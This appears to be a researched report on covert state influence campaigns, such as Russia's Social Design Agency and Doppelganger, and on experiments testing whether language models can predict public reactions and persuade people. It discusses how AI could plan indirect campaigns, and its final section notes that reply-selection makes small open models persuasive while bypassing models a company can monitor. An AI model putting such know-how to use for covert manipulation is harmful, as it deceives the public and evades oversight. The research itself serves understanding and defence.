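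The effect is even harder to determine. In a 2005 survey of African Americans, nearly half agreed that HIV was man-made. But they had grounds for suspicion unrelated to Moscow, because US government doctors had left hundreds of black men in Tuskegee, Alabama, untreated for syphilis over four decades. The rumour spread furthest among people who already had such fears, so nobody can say how much of the belief it caused.

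During the Covid pandemic, the US military used fake accounts in the names of Filipinos to raise doubts about vaccines and other aid that China was supplying, according to a Reuters investigation republished in Interaksyon's *Pentagon ran secret anti-vax campaign to undermine China during pandemic* (2024). The campaign was ostensibly about whether the products were safe, but its aim was to counter China's growing influence in the Philippines. Joel Schectman, one of the Reuters reporters, told Democracy Now! that officials in Washington feared they were "going to lose the Philippines".

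According to The Express Tribune, the Pentagon told the Philippine government in a document dated 25 June 2024 that it had "made some missteps" in its Covid messaging and that the campaign had been "misaligned with our priorities". The campaign was deliberately indirect in one sense, because its accounts gave Filipinos a medical reason to distrust China and concealed the strategic one. But every post about a Chinese vaccine was also openly about China. Schectman considered the campaign's impact impossible to measure. The Chinese vaccine Sinovac was the only one available in the Philippines at the time, so anyone the posts persuaded not to take it went without protection.

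In the Lynas case, the timing is the best evidence of intent. The network's accounts targeted two more companies in June 2022. According to Industrial Cyber's *Chinese hackers use Dragonbridge campaign to target rare earth mining companies*, the Canadian miner Appia had just announced a new rare-earth discovery in Saskatchewan, and USA Rare Earth a processing plant in Oklahoma. Operators who cared about pollution in Texas, or who only wanted Americans to quarrel, would have had little reason to follow a Canadian miner's drilling results. OpenAI's investigators add that China's 2021 five-year plan named advanced rare-earth materials as a priority.

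RANE's *A Beijing-Backed Information Campaign Targets the Western Rare Earth Industry* (2022) reports that accounts posing as neighbours of the planned site at Hondo, Texas, also reposted genuine statements by American politicians. Some posts came close to exposing the campaign by criticising President Biden's decision to use emergency powers to raise the US supply of critical minerals. Defense One called the approach "weaponized NIMBYism", after "not in my back yard", a phrase for opposition to building near one's home.

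SecurityWeek reported that the accounts drew little engagement, even in a public Facebook group opposed to Lynas. CyberScoop's *Chinese influence operation aimed to protect Beijing’s stake in rare earth mining* describes an unsuccessful attempt to start protests.

The plant ran into trouble anyway. Lynas later had difficulty with a wastewater permit at a different Texas site and with the commercial terms, and by mid-2025 it doubted that the plant would go ahead. An analyst who knew only the fake accounts' purpose and the plant's fate might credit the accounts with causing these problems.

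### Division with no decision in view

The Internet Research Agency was a company in St Petersburg that paid staff to pose as Americans online. One of its Facebook pages, Heart of Texas, promoted secession. In May 2016 the agency used that page to call a rally outside an Islamic centre in Houston, and used another of its pages, United Muslims of America, to call a counter-rally at the same place and time. Members of the public attended both rallies.

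US prosecutors indicted the Internet Research Agency and 13 Russians in February 2018, and described the agency's strategic goal as sowing discord in the American political system. The Senate Intelligence Committee reported in 2019 that the agency had targeted no group more than African Americans. The agency also worked to help Donald Trump in 2016, partly by discouraging black people from voting. That effort fits the definition, because it used posts about police violence to attract an audience and aimed to change an election result. Organizing both sides of a street protest fits it poorly, because Russia had nothing to gain from one side winning rather than the other. CREST's *Estimating the effects on the UK of state information influence and interference* lists the agency's attempts to inflame social tensions after the 2017 terrorist attacks in London and Manchester.

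Of the Internet Research Agency's posts, those about pipelines most resemble a covert campaign against a competing industry. In March 2018, Republican staff of the House Science Committee counted 9,097 agency posts on US energy policy or energy events between 2015 and 2017. They interpreted the posts as an attempt to hold back American oil and gas, which compete with Russian exports. That is possible, but the argument rests mainly on Russia's motive. Only about 4% of the agency's tweets concerned energy and the environment, and its staff posted about nearly every issue that angered Americans. Opportunism therefore explains the pipeline posts about as well as a deliberate plan does. The agency drew a few dozen people to a street protest in Houston, but a study of Twitter users who saw its posts found no measurable change in their views.

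The Paris graffiti is the clearest case of a small act reaching a large audience. At the end of October 2023, three weeks after Hamas attacked Israel, about 250 blue Stars of David appeared on buildings in and around the city. Politicians compared them to the Nazi-era marking of Jewish homes. According to RallyPoint's *Star of David graffiti in Paris*, investigators were more cautious. The buildings had no obvious Jewish connection, and a blue star looks like the Israeli flag, so the graffiti could have been a gesture of support. The operators didn't need to choose a message because people interpreted the stars for themselves.

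The campaign hired people to paint stars of David in Paris. French police arrested a Moldovan couple, and the Paris prosecutor, Laure Beccuau, said that someone living abroad had expressly ordered the graffiti. Euromaidan Press' *Moldova court cases reveal Russia’s transnational network* (2026) names the organiser as Anatoli Prizenco, a Moldovan who also recruited people for drone training camps in the Balkans. One recruit testified that Prizenco had approached him outside a grocery store in Chișinău and offered a paid two-week trip worth $300 to $500. Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia orchestrates the spray painting of stars of David in Paris* reports that Viginum, the French agency that monitors foreign manipulation, found that bots tied to the Russian network Doppelganger had fuelled the controversy on X. France's foreign ministry said the same network was the first to circulate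 photographs of the stars.

French domestic intelligence blamed the stars on the fifth division of the FSB, Russia's main security service, in a secret note that *Le Monde* revealed and a source described to The Local. No published document ties the stars to any decision that Russia wanted from France. Beccuau has said this and similar incidents were meant to spread discord, and by September 2025 her office had nine such files open, according to Fakti's *From red-handed graffiti to pig heads* (2025). On that evidence, the stars were an attempt to create general division. They caused a brief outcry, mostly from French politicians and newspapers.

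The same thing happened in May 2024, when three men put red handprints on the wall outside the Paris Holocaust memorial. Le Rubicon describes how local authorities, French media and Doppelganger-linked accounts all shared the images within hours, and how weeks of angry debate followed. The officials and journalists were doing their jobs, and a government can hardly ignore vandalism at a Holocaust memorial. Anyone who understands that has a workable model of how the target will react, without needing survey data.

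### How the Social Design Agency chose its themes

The best evidence of how planners pick a surface issue comes from the files of the Social Design Agency (SDA), a Moscow public relations firm that specialises in election campaigns. SDA helped run Doppelganger, a campaign best known for copying real news sites, such as those of *The Washington Post* and *Le Monde*, and filling the copies with invented articles. Journalists obtained thousands of SDA's files in 2024 and several dozen more in 2026. The US Department of Justice's *Affidavit in Support of Seizure Warrant* (2024) quotes at length from the FBI's own set.

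Ilya Gambashidze, the head of SDA, took notes on at least 20 meetings at the Russian Presidential Administration between April 2022 and April 2023. Participants proposed topics, and he recorded the reactions of Sergei Kiriyenko, President Putin's deputy chief of staff ("well received", "need to work"). In July 2022 Kiriyenko called the job "an impossible task" and backed out of an earlier agreement to work on five countries. The group settled on Germany because "the Germans are more dependent than the French". Someone suggested inventing a story about a rape by an American soldier. According to a later note, Kiriyenko would listen to no more than ten newsworthy events. The firm eventually drew up a table of 43 ideas for Germany under three themes, with an audience and a type of media for each.

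Most of those ideas were direct, such as a fake headline naming Chancellor Olaf Scholz employee of the month at the US embassy. But the files also contain plans that closely fit the definition, with the aim written down. At the meeting in January 2023, Gambashidze was assigned to list scenarios for ethnic, religious, racial and political conflict in the countries of interest. A project called "International Conflict Incitement", aimed at Germany and France, was meant to "escalate internal tensions in the countries allied with the United States" and so advance Russia's interests. It covered both real and artificial conflicts. *Leaked Russian Docs Reveal ‘Cognitive Strikes’ on the West* (Laine, Vunš and Lozovsky, 2026) reports that a planning paper from May 2023 went further and proposed "abandoning overtly pro-Russian messages". Many of the files in that second leak have no clear author, so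 some of the ideas may have come from the administration rather than SDA.

SDA's American plans show how its planners chose issues to serve their aim. Its analysts noted that no significant American politician was pro-Russian, which ruled out appealing to sympathy for Russia. But Americans were unhappy about petrol prices and inflation, and many thought the government spent too much abroad. The planners therefore wanted voters to conclude that the country should fix its own problems "instead of wasting money in Ukraine". They advised using as little fake news and as much realistic information as possible. Cardiff University's *Little Grey Men* describes a similar Russian plan for the 2024 US election, based on immigration, national sovereignty and the culture wars. These plans are only partly indirect because, although they use domestic grievances, the reader is still meant to end up thinking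 about Ukraine.

One proposal aimed to sway American Jewish voters before the 2024 election by first influencing opinion in Israel, where the public was divided over the government's reforms. The planners wanted to back the Israeli right, which they thought friendlier to Russia, through a website in three languages that would appear to be the work of unpaid activists.

The weak point in SDA's plans is their model of the target. SDA's paper on the United States describes one party's supporters as normal people and the other's as far-left globalists who promote the perversion of traditional morals. Its paper on Israel compares the anti-government protests there to the Maidan uprising in Ukraine. Both papers present the Russian government's opinions as analysis of foreigners. SDA tracked more than 2,800 influential people in 81 countries and put its monitoring into dashboards, but the leaked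 plans suggest that the data served only to illustrate conclusions the client already held.

Latvia is the case where outsiders can best compare the plan with actual conditions in the country. *Confrontation with Russia leads to poverty* (Dragiļeva, 2024), written for the investigative outlet Re:Baltica, examines the Social Design Agency's (SDA) file on Latvia. SDA wanted low-paid Russian-speaking teachers, doctors and police officers to see the help given to Ukrainian refugees as unfair and resent it. Its strategic aim was to weaken Latvian support for Ukraine and eventually shift the country's values towards Russia in a "peaceful social revolution".

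In 2022, a few staff in an office drew up a plan for a campaign in Latvia. Posts would first argue that the country's non-citizens, most of them Russian speakers, deserved more welfare. The angriest respondents would then move on to petitions, protests and letters to local governments, and political parties would slowly become involved after that. People now worry that an AI planning tool might design almost exactly this kind of many-step campaign.

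The planners knew a good deal about why their effort in Latvia would fail. In their analysis, they described a strong economy with low unemployment, complained that rising fuel prices had not caused serious conflict, and regretted that Latvia's Russian speakers had reacted "too negatively" to the invasion. They still proposed a campaign called "We are refugees too", in which people who had lived in Latvia for decades would claim to have become refugees when the Soviet Union collapsed. Dragiļeva took this as a sign of how little the planners understood Latvia.

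SDA did carry out part of the work. It copied the news portal Delfi and a Latvian petition site, and on the copied petition site a fake survey offered only answers implying that aid to Ukraine would make Latvia poor. Its daily quota for July and August 2022 was 8 to 10 posts and 40 to 60 comments. Some of the Latvian-language comments came from profiles with English names. Re:Baltica's fact-checkers saw no sign that the message about Russian speakers and refugees had caught on, and nothing on record suggests that anyone reached the petition stage.

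Later SDA projects left out Ukraine and Russia. In Germany, vandals filled the exhaust pipes of hundreds of cars with expanding foam and left stickers reading "Be greener!", apparently so that drivers would blame the Green Party, one of Ukraine's firmest supporters in German politics. In September 2025, people left pigs' heads marked "Macron" outside nine mosques and cultural centres in and around Paris. Serbian courts later convicted three participants and found that Russian intelligence had directed them. The same group had thrown green paint at synagogues. A participant in the leaked chats said the synagogue attacks were meant to discredit the French authorities for failing to stop antisemitism and to damage President Macron, who had criticised Israel.

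These campaigns are the closest to truly indirect ones, because a driver scraping foam out of an exhaust pipe had no reason to think about Ukraine. But their stated aim was only to affect a politician's reputation, with no explanation of how that would change French or German policy. Official confirmation is also incomplete. Forum 18 asked French domestic intelligence about Russian sponsorship for its article *Why did "intelligence service" sponsor attacks on French places of worship?*, but the agency declined to answer.

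SDA's list of projects for 2026 includes two that use AI. One is a "self-filling" knowledge base about Germany, which already holds more than 200,000 pages, and the other is an operation to produce hundreds of videos for France. Laine and colleagues describe these tools as collecting information and making content. Staff still seem to decide in meetings which domestic dispute to use.

### Success as reported to the client

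Thomas Rid, who studies the history of disinformation at Johns Hopkins University, thinks readers should ignore most of the many successes SDA claimed in its files. After going through the 2024 leak, he argued in *The Lies Russia Tells Itself* (Foreign Affairs, 2024) that the firm misled its funders about how well it was doing. It had little evidence that it had changed anyone's mind, so it presented Western alarm as evidence. On this reading, anxious Western coverage of Doppelganger helped the operation more than anything its staff wrote.

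The files support Rid on the main point. One SDA document opens with the claim that Western countries are "seriously concerned by the effectiveness of the project", and supports it with a list of 15 publications, including Meta and Microsoft reports meant to expose the operation. A promotional video for clients presents exposure in the Western press as a victory. The internal report on the pigs' heads ends with a long list of news articles. Pamment and Tsurtsumia (2025) examined more than 3,000 of the leaked documents in *Beyond Operation Doppelgänger* and likewise concluded that observers had overestimated the campaign's impact. They found that SDA had used the countermeasures against it to strengthen its own position.

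SDA did produce a large volume of work. CEPA's *We’re Winning, Say Russia’s Fake News Manufacturers* gives a figure of 33.9 million comments for the first third of 2024. Analysts for Germany's foreign ministry found more than 50,000 fake accounts that had posted over a million German-language messages in about four weeks that winter. SDA exaggerated by treating this output as influence. Its targets were for comments, views and subscribers, such as 60,000 comments a month for France and Germany together. Its dashboards also tracked public opinion, but opinion on Ukraine changes with gas prices and news from the front, and a dashboard can't separate those effects from the effect of a cartoon.

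Rid's argument assumes that Kiriyenko's office was paying SDA to change minds, but the office may have had another aim. In a message leaked in 2026, the writer argues that taking part in influence campaigns everywhere strengthens "the image of a global Russian power". If the office wanted Russia to look formidable, a front page in *Le Monde* about Russian interference served that aim, and SDA was reporting a real success. The client was not simply credulous, either. After the first leak, an official demanded to know why anyone had taken notes at closed meetings, and somebody seems to have been watching Gambashidze's movements.

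The reports are poor material for improving a campaign. A human or AI planner would learn from them how to attract press coverage, which is often the wrong goal for an indirect campaign because press coverage is how most sponsors get caught.

### The campaigns nobody caught

Every case here is on record because something went wrong for the sponsor. An archive opened after the Soviet bloc collapsed, police made arrests, an employee leaked the files, or accounts reused tricks that investigators already knew. Exposure can also take years, as when Reuters reported on the Philippine campaign about three years after it ended.

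Exposed cases can't show how often indirect campaigns succeed, because nobody knows whether investigators are more likely to catch the successes or the failures. Suppose that states ran 100 campaigns and 20 of them worked. If investigators catch 60% of the failures but only 20% of the successes, because successful campaigns blend into local politics, the record will contain 48 failures and 4 successes, an apparent success rate of about 8% instead of the real 20%. If success instead draws attention, investigators might catch 60% of the successes and only 30% of the failures. The record would then contain 12 successes and 24 failures, an apparent success rate of about 33%.

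The record probably underrepresents indirect campaigns in particular, because investigators usually notice an operation when its content serves a foreign government. The Lynas network attacked China's commercial rivals, and Doppelganger published articles urging Americans to abandon Ukraine. Investigators would discover a campaign that never mentioned its real target only if its operators were careless with accounts or money, or if someone defected. Coverage is also uneven because Western companies and researchers do most of this work, and they look hardest at Russia, China and Iran.

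Leaks partly solve the problem, since a contractor's files include plans the public never heard about. The second SDA leak contains several that were never carried out or never reported. One was to desecrate a Paris monument to Charles de Gaulle using vandals who would believe they were working for Ukraine. Another was to float 30 sex dolls down the Seine with an anti-migrant slogan. Reporters have not described finding evidence in either leak of a policy that changed because of a campaign no outsider noticed. SDA had a strong incentive to boast of such a success, so the lack of any such report is modest evidence that it never had one. However, this evidence covers only one contractor, which had poor security and sought publicity. An intelligence service that valued secrecy might have a different record.

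Analysts also have to avoid assuming that undocumented successes exist. Someone who believes the best campaigns are invisible can explain away any lack of records and start to suspect a campaign behind every delayed factory. Until more archives are opened, the lack of documented successes leaves it uncertain how often these campaigns work and can't be used as evidence either way.

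## Experiments on predicting public reactions with AI

The Social Design Agency's planners had opinion data on Latvia but proposed a campaign that their own analysis gave them reason to doubt. A language model might have predicted Latvians' reactions better than they did. Social scientists and pollsters have spent several years testing a similar use of language models, mostly in the hope of making surveys cheaper, by comparing simulated people's responses with those of real people.

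An indirect campaign requires predictions that differ a lot in difficulty. Planners have to know what people currently think about an issue such as power bills, and how a given message would change those views. The hardest task is predicting what happens over the following months, as residents complain, newspapers report the complaints and officials respond. A model can estimate current opinion well and still be useless for predicting a sequence of reactions.

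### How researchers make synthetic respondents

The cheapest method is the demographic prompt. A researcher writes a short profile, such as a 68-year-old white Republican who farms in Ohio, and asks a language model how that person would answer a survey question. The researcher repeats this for perhaps a thousand profiles, chosen to match the population's mix of ages, races and incomes, and adds up the answers. *Synthetic respondents*, an online explainer, credits Argyle and colleagues with naming this "silicon sampling" in 2023.

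A digital twin imitates one real person rather than a type of person. The researcher puts that person's words or past answers into the prompt, holds back the answers to be predicted, and asks the model to respond as the person would. The best-known twins come from *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024). An AI interviewed 1,052 American adults for about two hours each about their lives and their views on society. The transcripts averaged about 6,500 words. The same people also answered surveys, played games for real money and took part in five experiments.

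Fine-tuning changes the model itself by continuing its training on real people's answers, to bring its predictions closer to those answers. Kolluri, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, fine-tuned models on individual responses from past experiments, using a dataset of 2.9 million responses from 400,491 participants.

Researchers score a twin by comparing its answers with those of its human counterpart, but the score means little without a baseline. On 150 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, Park and colleagues found that random guessing gets 35% right and always choosing the sample's most common answer gets 59.3%. When the participants answered again two weeks later, they gave the same answers only 79.5% of the time, which is a practical ceiling for any twin.

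Many researchers divide a twin's accuracy by this ceiling. On that measure, twins based on interviews scored 85% in the 2024 version of the study. The current version uses Claude Opus 5.5, a much newer model, and its twins score about 87% with interviews and 92% with both interviews and surveys. For comparison, giving everybody the most common answer would score 75%.

### Two studies of digital twins

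The largest independent test was much less encouraging. Peng, Brucks and colleagues (2026), in *Digital twins are funhouse mirrors*, built twins of Americans who had each answered more than 500 questions. They then invited those people back for 19 new studies, which had 1,784 participants in all and covered 164 outcomes, such as attitudes to hiring algorithms and willingness to share misinformation. They measured accuracy by how close each twin's answer was to the person's, so a twin that answered 6 on a seven-point scale when the person answered 5 scored 0.833.

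| What the predictor knows | Park and colleagues, share of identical answers | Peng and colleagues, closeness of answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing; it guesses at random | 35% | 0.629 |
| Nothing about the individual | 59.3% (most common answer) | 0.734 (model with no profile) |
| Demographics | 60.4% | 0.746 |
| Detailed personal data | 72.8% (interview and surveys) | 0.748 (over 500 answers) |
| The person's own earlier answers | 79.5% | no figure |

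The two columns use different measures, so only the gaps within each column are comparable. Demographics add almost nothing in either study. An operator with only census and electoral data, like the one behind the Malaysian platform, would therefore learn little about individual voters by asking a language model to simulate them.

Detailed personal data helped a lot in Park and colleagues' study and hardly at all in Peng and colleagues'. A likelier explanation than the choice of models is that Park and colleagues asked about subjects close to what people had already discussed, while Peng and colleagues asked about matters that the original 500 questions had mostly not touched. Even after removing duplicate questions, Park and colleagues estimate that the interviews stated the answer to about one question in ten and gave a basis for inferring about four in ten. If the choice of questions does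 explain the difference, a twin is good at predicting views close to what its maker already knows about a person, and much worse at predicting reactions to a new dispute. Newer models may still account for some of the difference, since Peng and colleagues mainly used GPT-4.1, from April 2025, but they did no better with GPT-5, Gemini or DeepSeek.

Peng and colleagues also measured whether twins could tell people apart, for example by predicting which people would be keener to share an article. This matters more for choosing an audience than how close each twin's answers are to the person's. The average correlation between twins and people was 0.20, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. For twins given only demographic data, it was 0.145. Results were weaker on political questions and on questions where one answer was more socially acceptable than the others.

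People's actions are harder to simulate than their stated opinions. In the games for real money, none of Park and colleagues' prompted twins predicted people's choices more closely than the sample average did, and the interviews didn't improve the predictions. The simulated players behaved too rationally. Campaigns usually try to get people to do something, such as write to a councillor, and a model that predicts their opinions accurately may still be wrong about whether they'll do it.

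### Estimating average opinion

A poll only needs accurate totals, so errors about individuals can cancel out. In the best-known early test, Argyle and colleagues wrote profiles of thousands of respondents to the American National Election Studies and used a language model to predict how each had voted between 2012 and 2020. The model matched 90% of their choices, according to Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* The result was impressive, but the model's training data may have included a great deal about those elections, and votes are easy to guess in a country as partisan as the United States.

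In *Synthetic replacements for human survey data*, Bisbee and colleagues (2024) found that ChatGPT's average answers closely resembled those of real respondents. However, the spread of opinion and the links between people's characteristics and their answers did not match the real data. The same prompt also gave different results over three months.

The fairest test of prediction came from Verasight, which sells surveys of real people and so has an interest in the test's result. Its researchers drew 1,000 profiles for each of 14 states with a competitive Senate race in 2026, and asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol how likely each simulated person was to vote for each party. They froze the forecasts five weeks before the election. The forecasts missed the margin between the parties by an average of 8.3 points, with large misses given extra weight, while polling averages from the same day missed by 6.4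 points. The model predicted nine winners correctly, and the polls predicted ten.

Some of that gap may be luck, since there were only 14 races, and the synthetic forecasts were not terrible. But they relied on human data, because the researchers had calibrated their profiles to the 2024 results and to Pew's 2026 figures on party identification. The model also erred most among young voters, independents and people who hadn't voted in 2024. These groups have the least settled views, and a campaign would probably most want to predict them.

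An election is also a familiar subject for a model. Verasight had earlier built the strongest synthetic polling method it could and compared the results with its own surveys. Verasight's *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?* found that synthetic samples could recover the broad pattern of partisan opinion on a few prominent political questions but failed on almost everything else. An indirect campaign against a factory would depend on local questions, which a model has probably read little about.

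When asked about unfamiliar subjects, Peng and colleagues' digital twins missed the human average by about a third of a standard deviation. Asking ten people at random would give roughly the same error, so a planner who could afford a small poll would get a better estimate from the poll.

### Errors within groups

An accurate overall estimate can hide large errors for the groups within it. *Synthetic Sampling Report IV* (Morris and Leff, 2026) summarises Verasight's first study, in which national estimates on common political questions were accurate to within four points, but errors for subgroups averaged ten points and reached 30 for the smallest.

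These errors are harder to correct because they don't always run in the same direction. In *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?*, a Pew Research Center report, Smith and colleagues (2026) found that twins were especially error-prone for Republicans and Black adults. In a chapter of the same report, *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (2026), they add that synthetic respondents exaggerate the differences between groups and make some answers look nearly universal. In Verasight's Senate test, the model instead understated the differences between groups. In a 2026 *Nature* study of survey experiments, GPT-4 was somewhat more accurate for white and Republican samples. A planner would have to ask real people to find out which way the errors ran for each new question.

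Some of the prediction errors come from stereotyping. Kennedy, Shor and Austin (2026) found that models rely heavily on partisan stereotypes, with much less evidence that they use a respondent's other characteristics well. Reordering the same facts in the prompt could also change predictions dramatically. An operator could average the predictions from several versions of the prompt, but averaging removes only the random part of the error.

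There is much less evidence from outside the United States. Park and colleagues collected all their data in English from Americans and leave open whether their method works in other languages and cultures. The studies by Peng and colleagues, Verasight and Pew are also American. None of them shows how well a model would predict the responses of a Russian-speaking nurse in Latvia. Predictions may be less accurate for some populations because models learn from text and those populations write much less of it online. Foreign sponsors will often be interested in the places for which there is the least evidence.

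### Right averages, wrong issue

A planner can choose the wrong surface issue even with a model that predicts every group's average exactly. Suppose 1,200 people live near a proposed factory, 800 in a town and 400 on farms. The planner wants to know whether power bills or well water would bring more of them to a hearing. Each resident's anger about each issue runs from 0 to 10, and only people at 9 or above will turn up.

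| | Power bills | Well water |
|---|---|---|
| Town, 800 people | Everyone at 6 | 100 people at 10, 700 at 2 |
| Town average | 6 | 3 |
| Farms, 400 people | Everyone at 7 | 100 people at 10, 300 at 2 |
| Farm average | 7 | 4 |
| People at the hearing | 0 | 200 |

Power bills have the higher average concern in both groups, so a model that reports all four averages correctly will recommend them as the meeting's topic, and nobody will come. Well water would have filled the room because a minority is furious about it. The planner needs to know about that minority, but synthetic respondents tend to miss it because they cluster around the typical answer. In Peng and colleagues' study, the answers of digital twins (AI simulations of individual people) varied less than people's answers on 154 of the 164 outcomes.

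More detailed data restores some of this variety. In Park and colleagues' study, answers from demographic prompts varied 70% as much as real ones, and adding interviews and surveys raised that to 87%. However, the model may still attribute the more varied answers to the wrong people. A model that correctly identified the 200 would also have to predict what they would ask the board to do.

### Predicting the effect of a message

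A model may have been trained on a poll showing that 60% of residents oppose a factory and still be unable to predict whether a story about their bills would raise the figure to 61% or 70%. *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (2026) makes this objection in its title. A treatment effect is the difference that a message or other intervention makes, compared with not receiving it.

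Language models have predicted public reactions surprisingly well. For *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* (2024), Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues collected 70 survey experiments on representative samples of Americans, with 476 effects and 105,165 participants. They had GPT-4 answer each version of each survey as a range of simulated Americans, and used the difference between its average answers to two versions as its prediction of the effect. The predictions had a correlation of 0.85 with the real effects and were at least as accurate as those of human forecasters.

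The *Nature* study, led by Ashwini Ashokkumar, is the published version of this work and included almost 120,000 participants. The correlation stayed high for experiments that were not yet public when GPT-4's training data ended, so the model was not simply reproducing results from that data. But Steve Bickley, an economist at Queensland University of Technology, points out that GPT-4 predicted effects about twice as large as the real ones. Combining its forecasts with human ones worked better than either alone.

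A tool like this is better at ranking messages than at predicting the size of their effects. That would let an operator pick the best of 20 drafts, but not decide whether the campaign is worth running, because a message predicted to move opinion by six points might move it by only three, which the board might not notice. Ashokkumar's team also tested whether GPT-4 could identify social media posts likely to make people less willing to be vaccinated against Covid, which was the aim of the Pentagon's posts in the Philippines. Bickley warns that ranking harmful messages in this way needs its own safeguards.

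Park and colleagues found even more exaggeration in their five experiments. Their best twins overestimated effects by a median factor of 4.9, and demographic prompts by 8.2, although the best twins' predictions still had a correlation of 0.92 with the real effects. Part of the exaggeration arises because researchers usually divide an effect by the spread of people's answers, to make different questions comparable. If simulated answers vary only 70% as much as real ones, that alone makes the same effect look 43% larger.

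In one of the five experiments, real participants showed no detectable effect, but simulations prompted with demographic information showed a significant positive effect and digital twins based on survey answers showed a significant negative one. Someone who screened hundreds of messages this way would select some that only appeared to work, and couldn't identify them without a trial on real people.

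Models do worse when an effect depends on who receives the message. *The AI interviewer* describes a study in which Cui and colleagues used GPT-4 to replicate 154 psychology experiments. The model recovered 76% of the main effects but only 47% of the interactions, where one factor changes the effect of another. A story about rising land prices, for instance, might please farmers who own their land and anger those who rent. Choosing a surface issue depends heavily on such differences.

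Field experiments are closer to a campaign because they measure what people do in ordinary life. *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models* (Chen, Hu and Lu, 2025) used a large language model to predict the outcomes of 276 field experiments from leading economics research, with 78% accuracy. That figure is hard to judge without knowing how often a simple rule, such as expecting every intervention to work, would have been right. The model did particularly poorly on experiments about ethnicity, social norms and ethical dilemmas, which are subjects the Social Design Agency kept returning to.

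Training a model on human behaviour may improve its predictions. Kolluri and colleagues report that fine-tuning made their model's predictions 36% more aligned with human answers on studies it had never seen. But such training doesn't always carry over to new tasks. When Peng and colleagues rebuilt their digital twins on Centaur, a model that other researchers had trained to predict human behaviour, the twins' predictions got worse, possibly because Centaur is built on an older and weaker language model.

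Officials often act on what they think the public believes, and predicting this is different from predicting what the public believes. *Can large language models predict public perceptions of support for climate action* tested how well several models could predict the support for climate action that people in 125 countries perceived around them. The researchers expected each added fact to improve the predictions, especially each country's actual willingness to contribute. This held for Claude and Llama, but GPT and Gemini got worse with that figure because they gave it too much weight. They treated what people want as a guide to what people think others want. A planner who made the same mistake about a county board would misjudge how much the board feared its voters.

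### Simulated societies

To predict a sequence of reactions, researchers let synthetic respondents react to one another. Each simulated person, or agent, has a profile and a memory. It sees posts from the accounts it follows, decides whether to reply, and may change its view before the next round. Joon Sung Park and others started this line of work with *Generative Agents* (2023), in which 25 agents lived in a virtual town for two days. News of a Valentine's Day party spread among them, and the share of pairs who knew each other rose from 16.7% to 74%. The experiment tested whether the town seemed believable but did not compare it with a real one.

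The simulations have since grown. *Beyond Static Responses* (2025) describes AgentSociety, a platform with more than 10,000 agents. Large simulations are expensive, so some projects use language models only for the most influential people. In *SocioVerse2* (2026), researchers recreated social media disputes by simulating 1,000 real participants in each. A language model played the 300 most influential and active users, based on their profiles and past posts, and simple mathematical rules updated the attitudes of the other 700.

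Some of these simulations resemble real events. *DynamiX* (2025) compared its simulated attitudes with the real course of several public controversies and reported a close match. It also found that simulators driven by language models tend to make everyone converge too quickly around a few core users. In a 2024 study reviewed in *Beyond Static Responses*, Chuang and colleagues found that their agents leaned towards accurate information and so drifted into agreement with the scientific evidence. A propagandist who tested a false rumour on such agents would see it fail, even if it might spread among real people.

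Matching the past is also a weak test. *Simulating Public Administration Crisis* (2023) warns that agents might replay events from the language model's training data, and might behave more uniformly the longer a simulation runs. *SocioVerse2* feeds real news into the simulation at set points, which is a sensible way to study how people responded to each development. But someone planning a campaign doesn't have next month's news, and much of the uncertainty comes from not knowing it.

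None of these projects appears to have recorded a forecast of a whole chain of public reactions before an event and scored it afterwards, as Verasight did with its Senate race forecasts. The developers mostly make more limited claims. *POSIM* (2026), which introduces a simulator for managing public opinion, acknowledges that no reliable system yet exists for simulating how complex public opinion evolves. *Coupling Macro Dynamics and Micro States for Long-Horizon Social Simulation* (2026) cautions that its measures don't establish whether an intervention would work in real settings. *LLM-Agent-based Social Simulation for Attitude Diffusion* (Reji, 2026) presents its simulator of attitudes to immigration as a way to test theories and explicitly not as a prediction machine. A 2026 review by Larooij and Törnberg, cited in *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness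 Audits* (2026), calls validation the field's central challenge.

An AI planning tool could also forecast without simulating a society, by reading the news and weighing similar cases as a good analyst would. Models have become strong at this. In a July post cited in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute concluded that models had probably matched superforecasters, the people with the best records in forecasting tournaments, on a benchmark called ForecastBench. This is better evidence of useful foresight than any simulated town. But estimating whether something will happen is easier than knowing which action would make it happen, and forecasting questions rarely concern anything as local as a county planning board.

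Errors also compound in long plans. If a planner predicts each reaction correctly 78% of the time, the rate Chen and colleagues found for single experiments, and the errors are independent, then four predictions in a row will all be correct only 37% of the time. An operator can avoid much of this problem by predicting one step, observing the result and then planning the next. This requires assessing each result honestly, which the Social Design Agency did not do when it counted comments and press coverage as success.

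## Experiments on AI persuasion and targeting

Predicting how people will react to a message helps a campaign only if the message can influence them. In most experiments on whether AI can persuade people, participants rate their agreement with a political statement, chat with a language model instructed to change their minds, and then rate the statement again. A randomly chosen control group chats about a nonpolitical topic or does not chat at all. The effect is the difference between the two groups' final ratings, usually in points on a scale from 0 to 100.

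### Facts, training and size

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest set of these experiments, with 76,977 responses from UK adults, 707 political issues and 19 models. The average chat lasted nine minutes. Talking to GPT-4o moved opinion by about 9 points, while reading a 200-word message by the same model moved it by about 6. The researchers also varied the models' size, training and instructions to see what made them more persuasive.

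| Change | Gain in points | Effect without it |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times more computing power in training | 1.6 | 10.6 |
| A later version of GPT-4o, similar in size but with different further training | 3.5 | 8.6 |
| A reward model that picks replies, on open models | 2.3 | 7.3 |
| The same, on commercial models | 0.6 | 9.8 |
| Instructions to use facts and evidence | 2.3 | 8.3 |
| Personal information about the user | 0.4 | 8.5 |

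The chatbot drafts at least 12 replies, and a second model, the reward model, predicts how far each would shift the user's opinion. The chatbot then sends the reply with the largest predicted shift. This made a small Llama model, which anyone can download, about as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. An operator who wants a persuasive chatbot therefore doesn't need the largest model, or one that an AI company can monitor.

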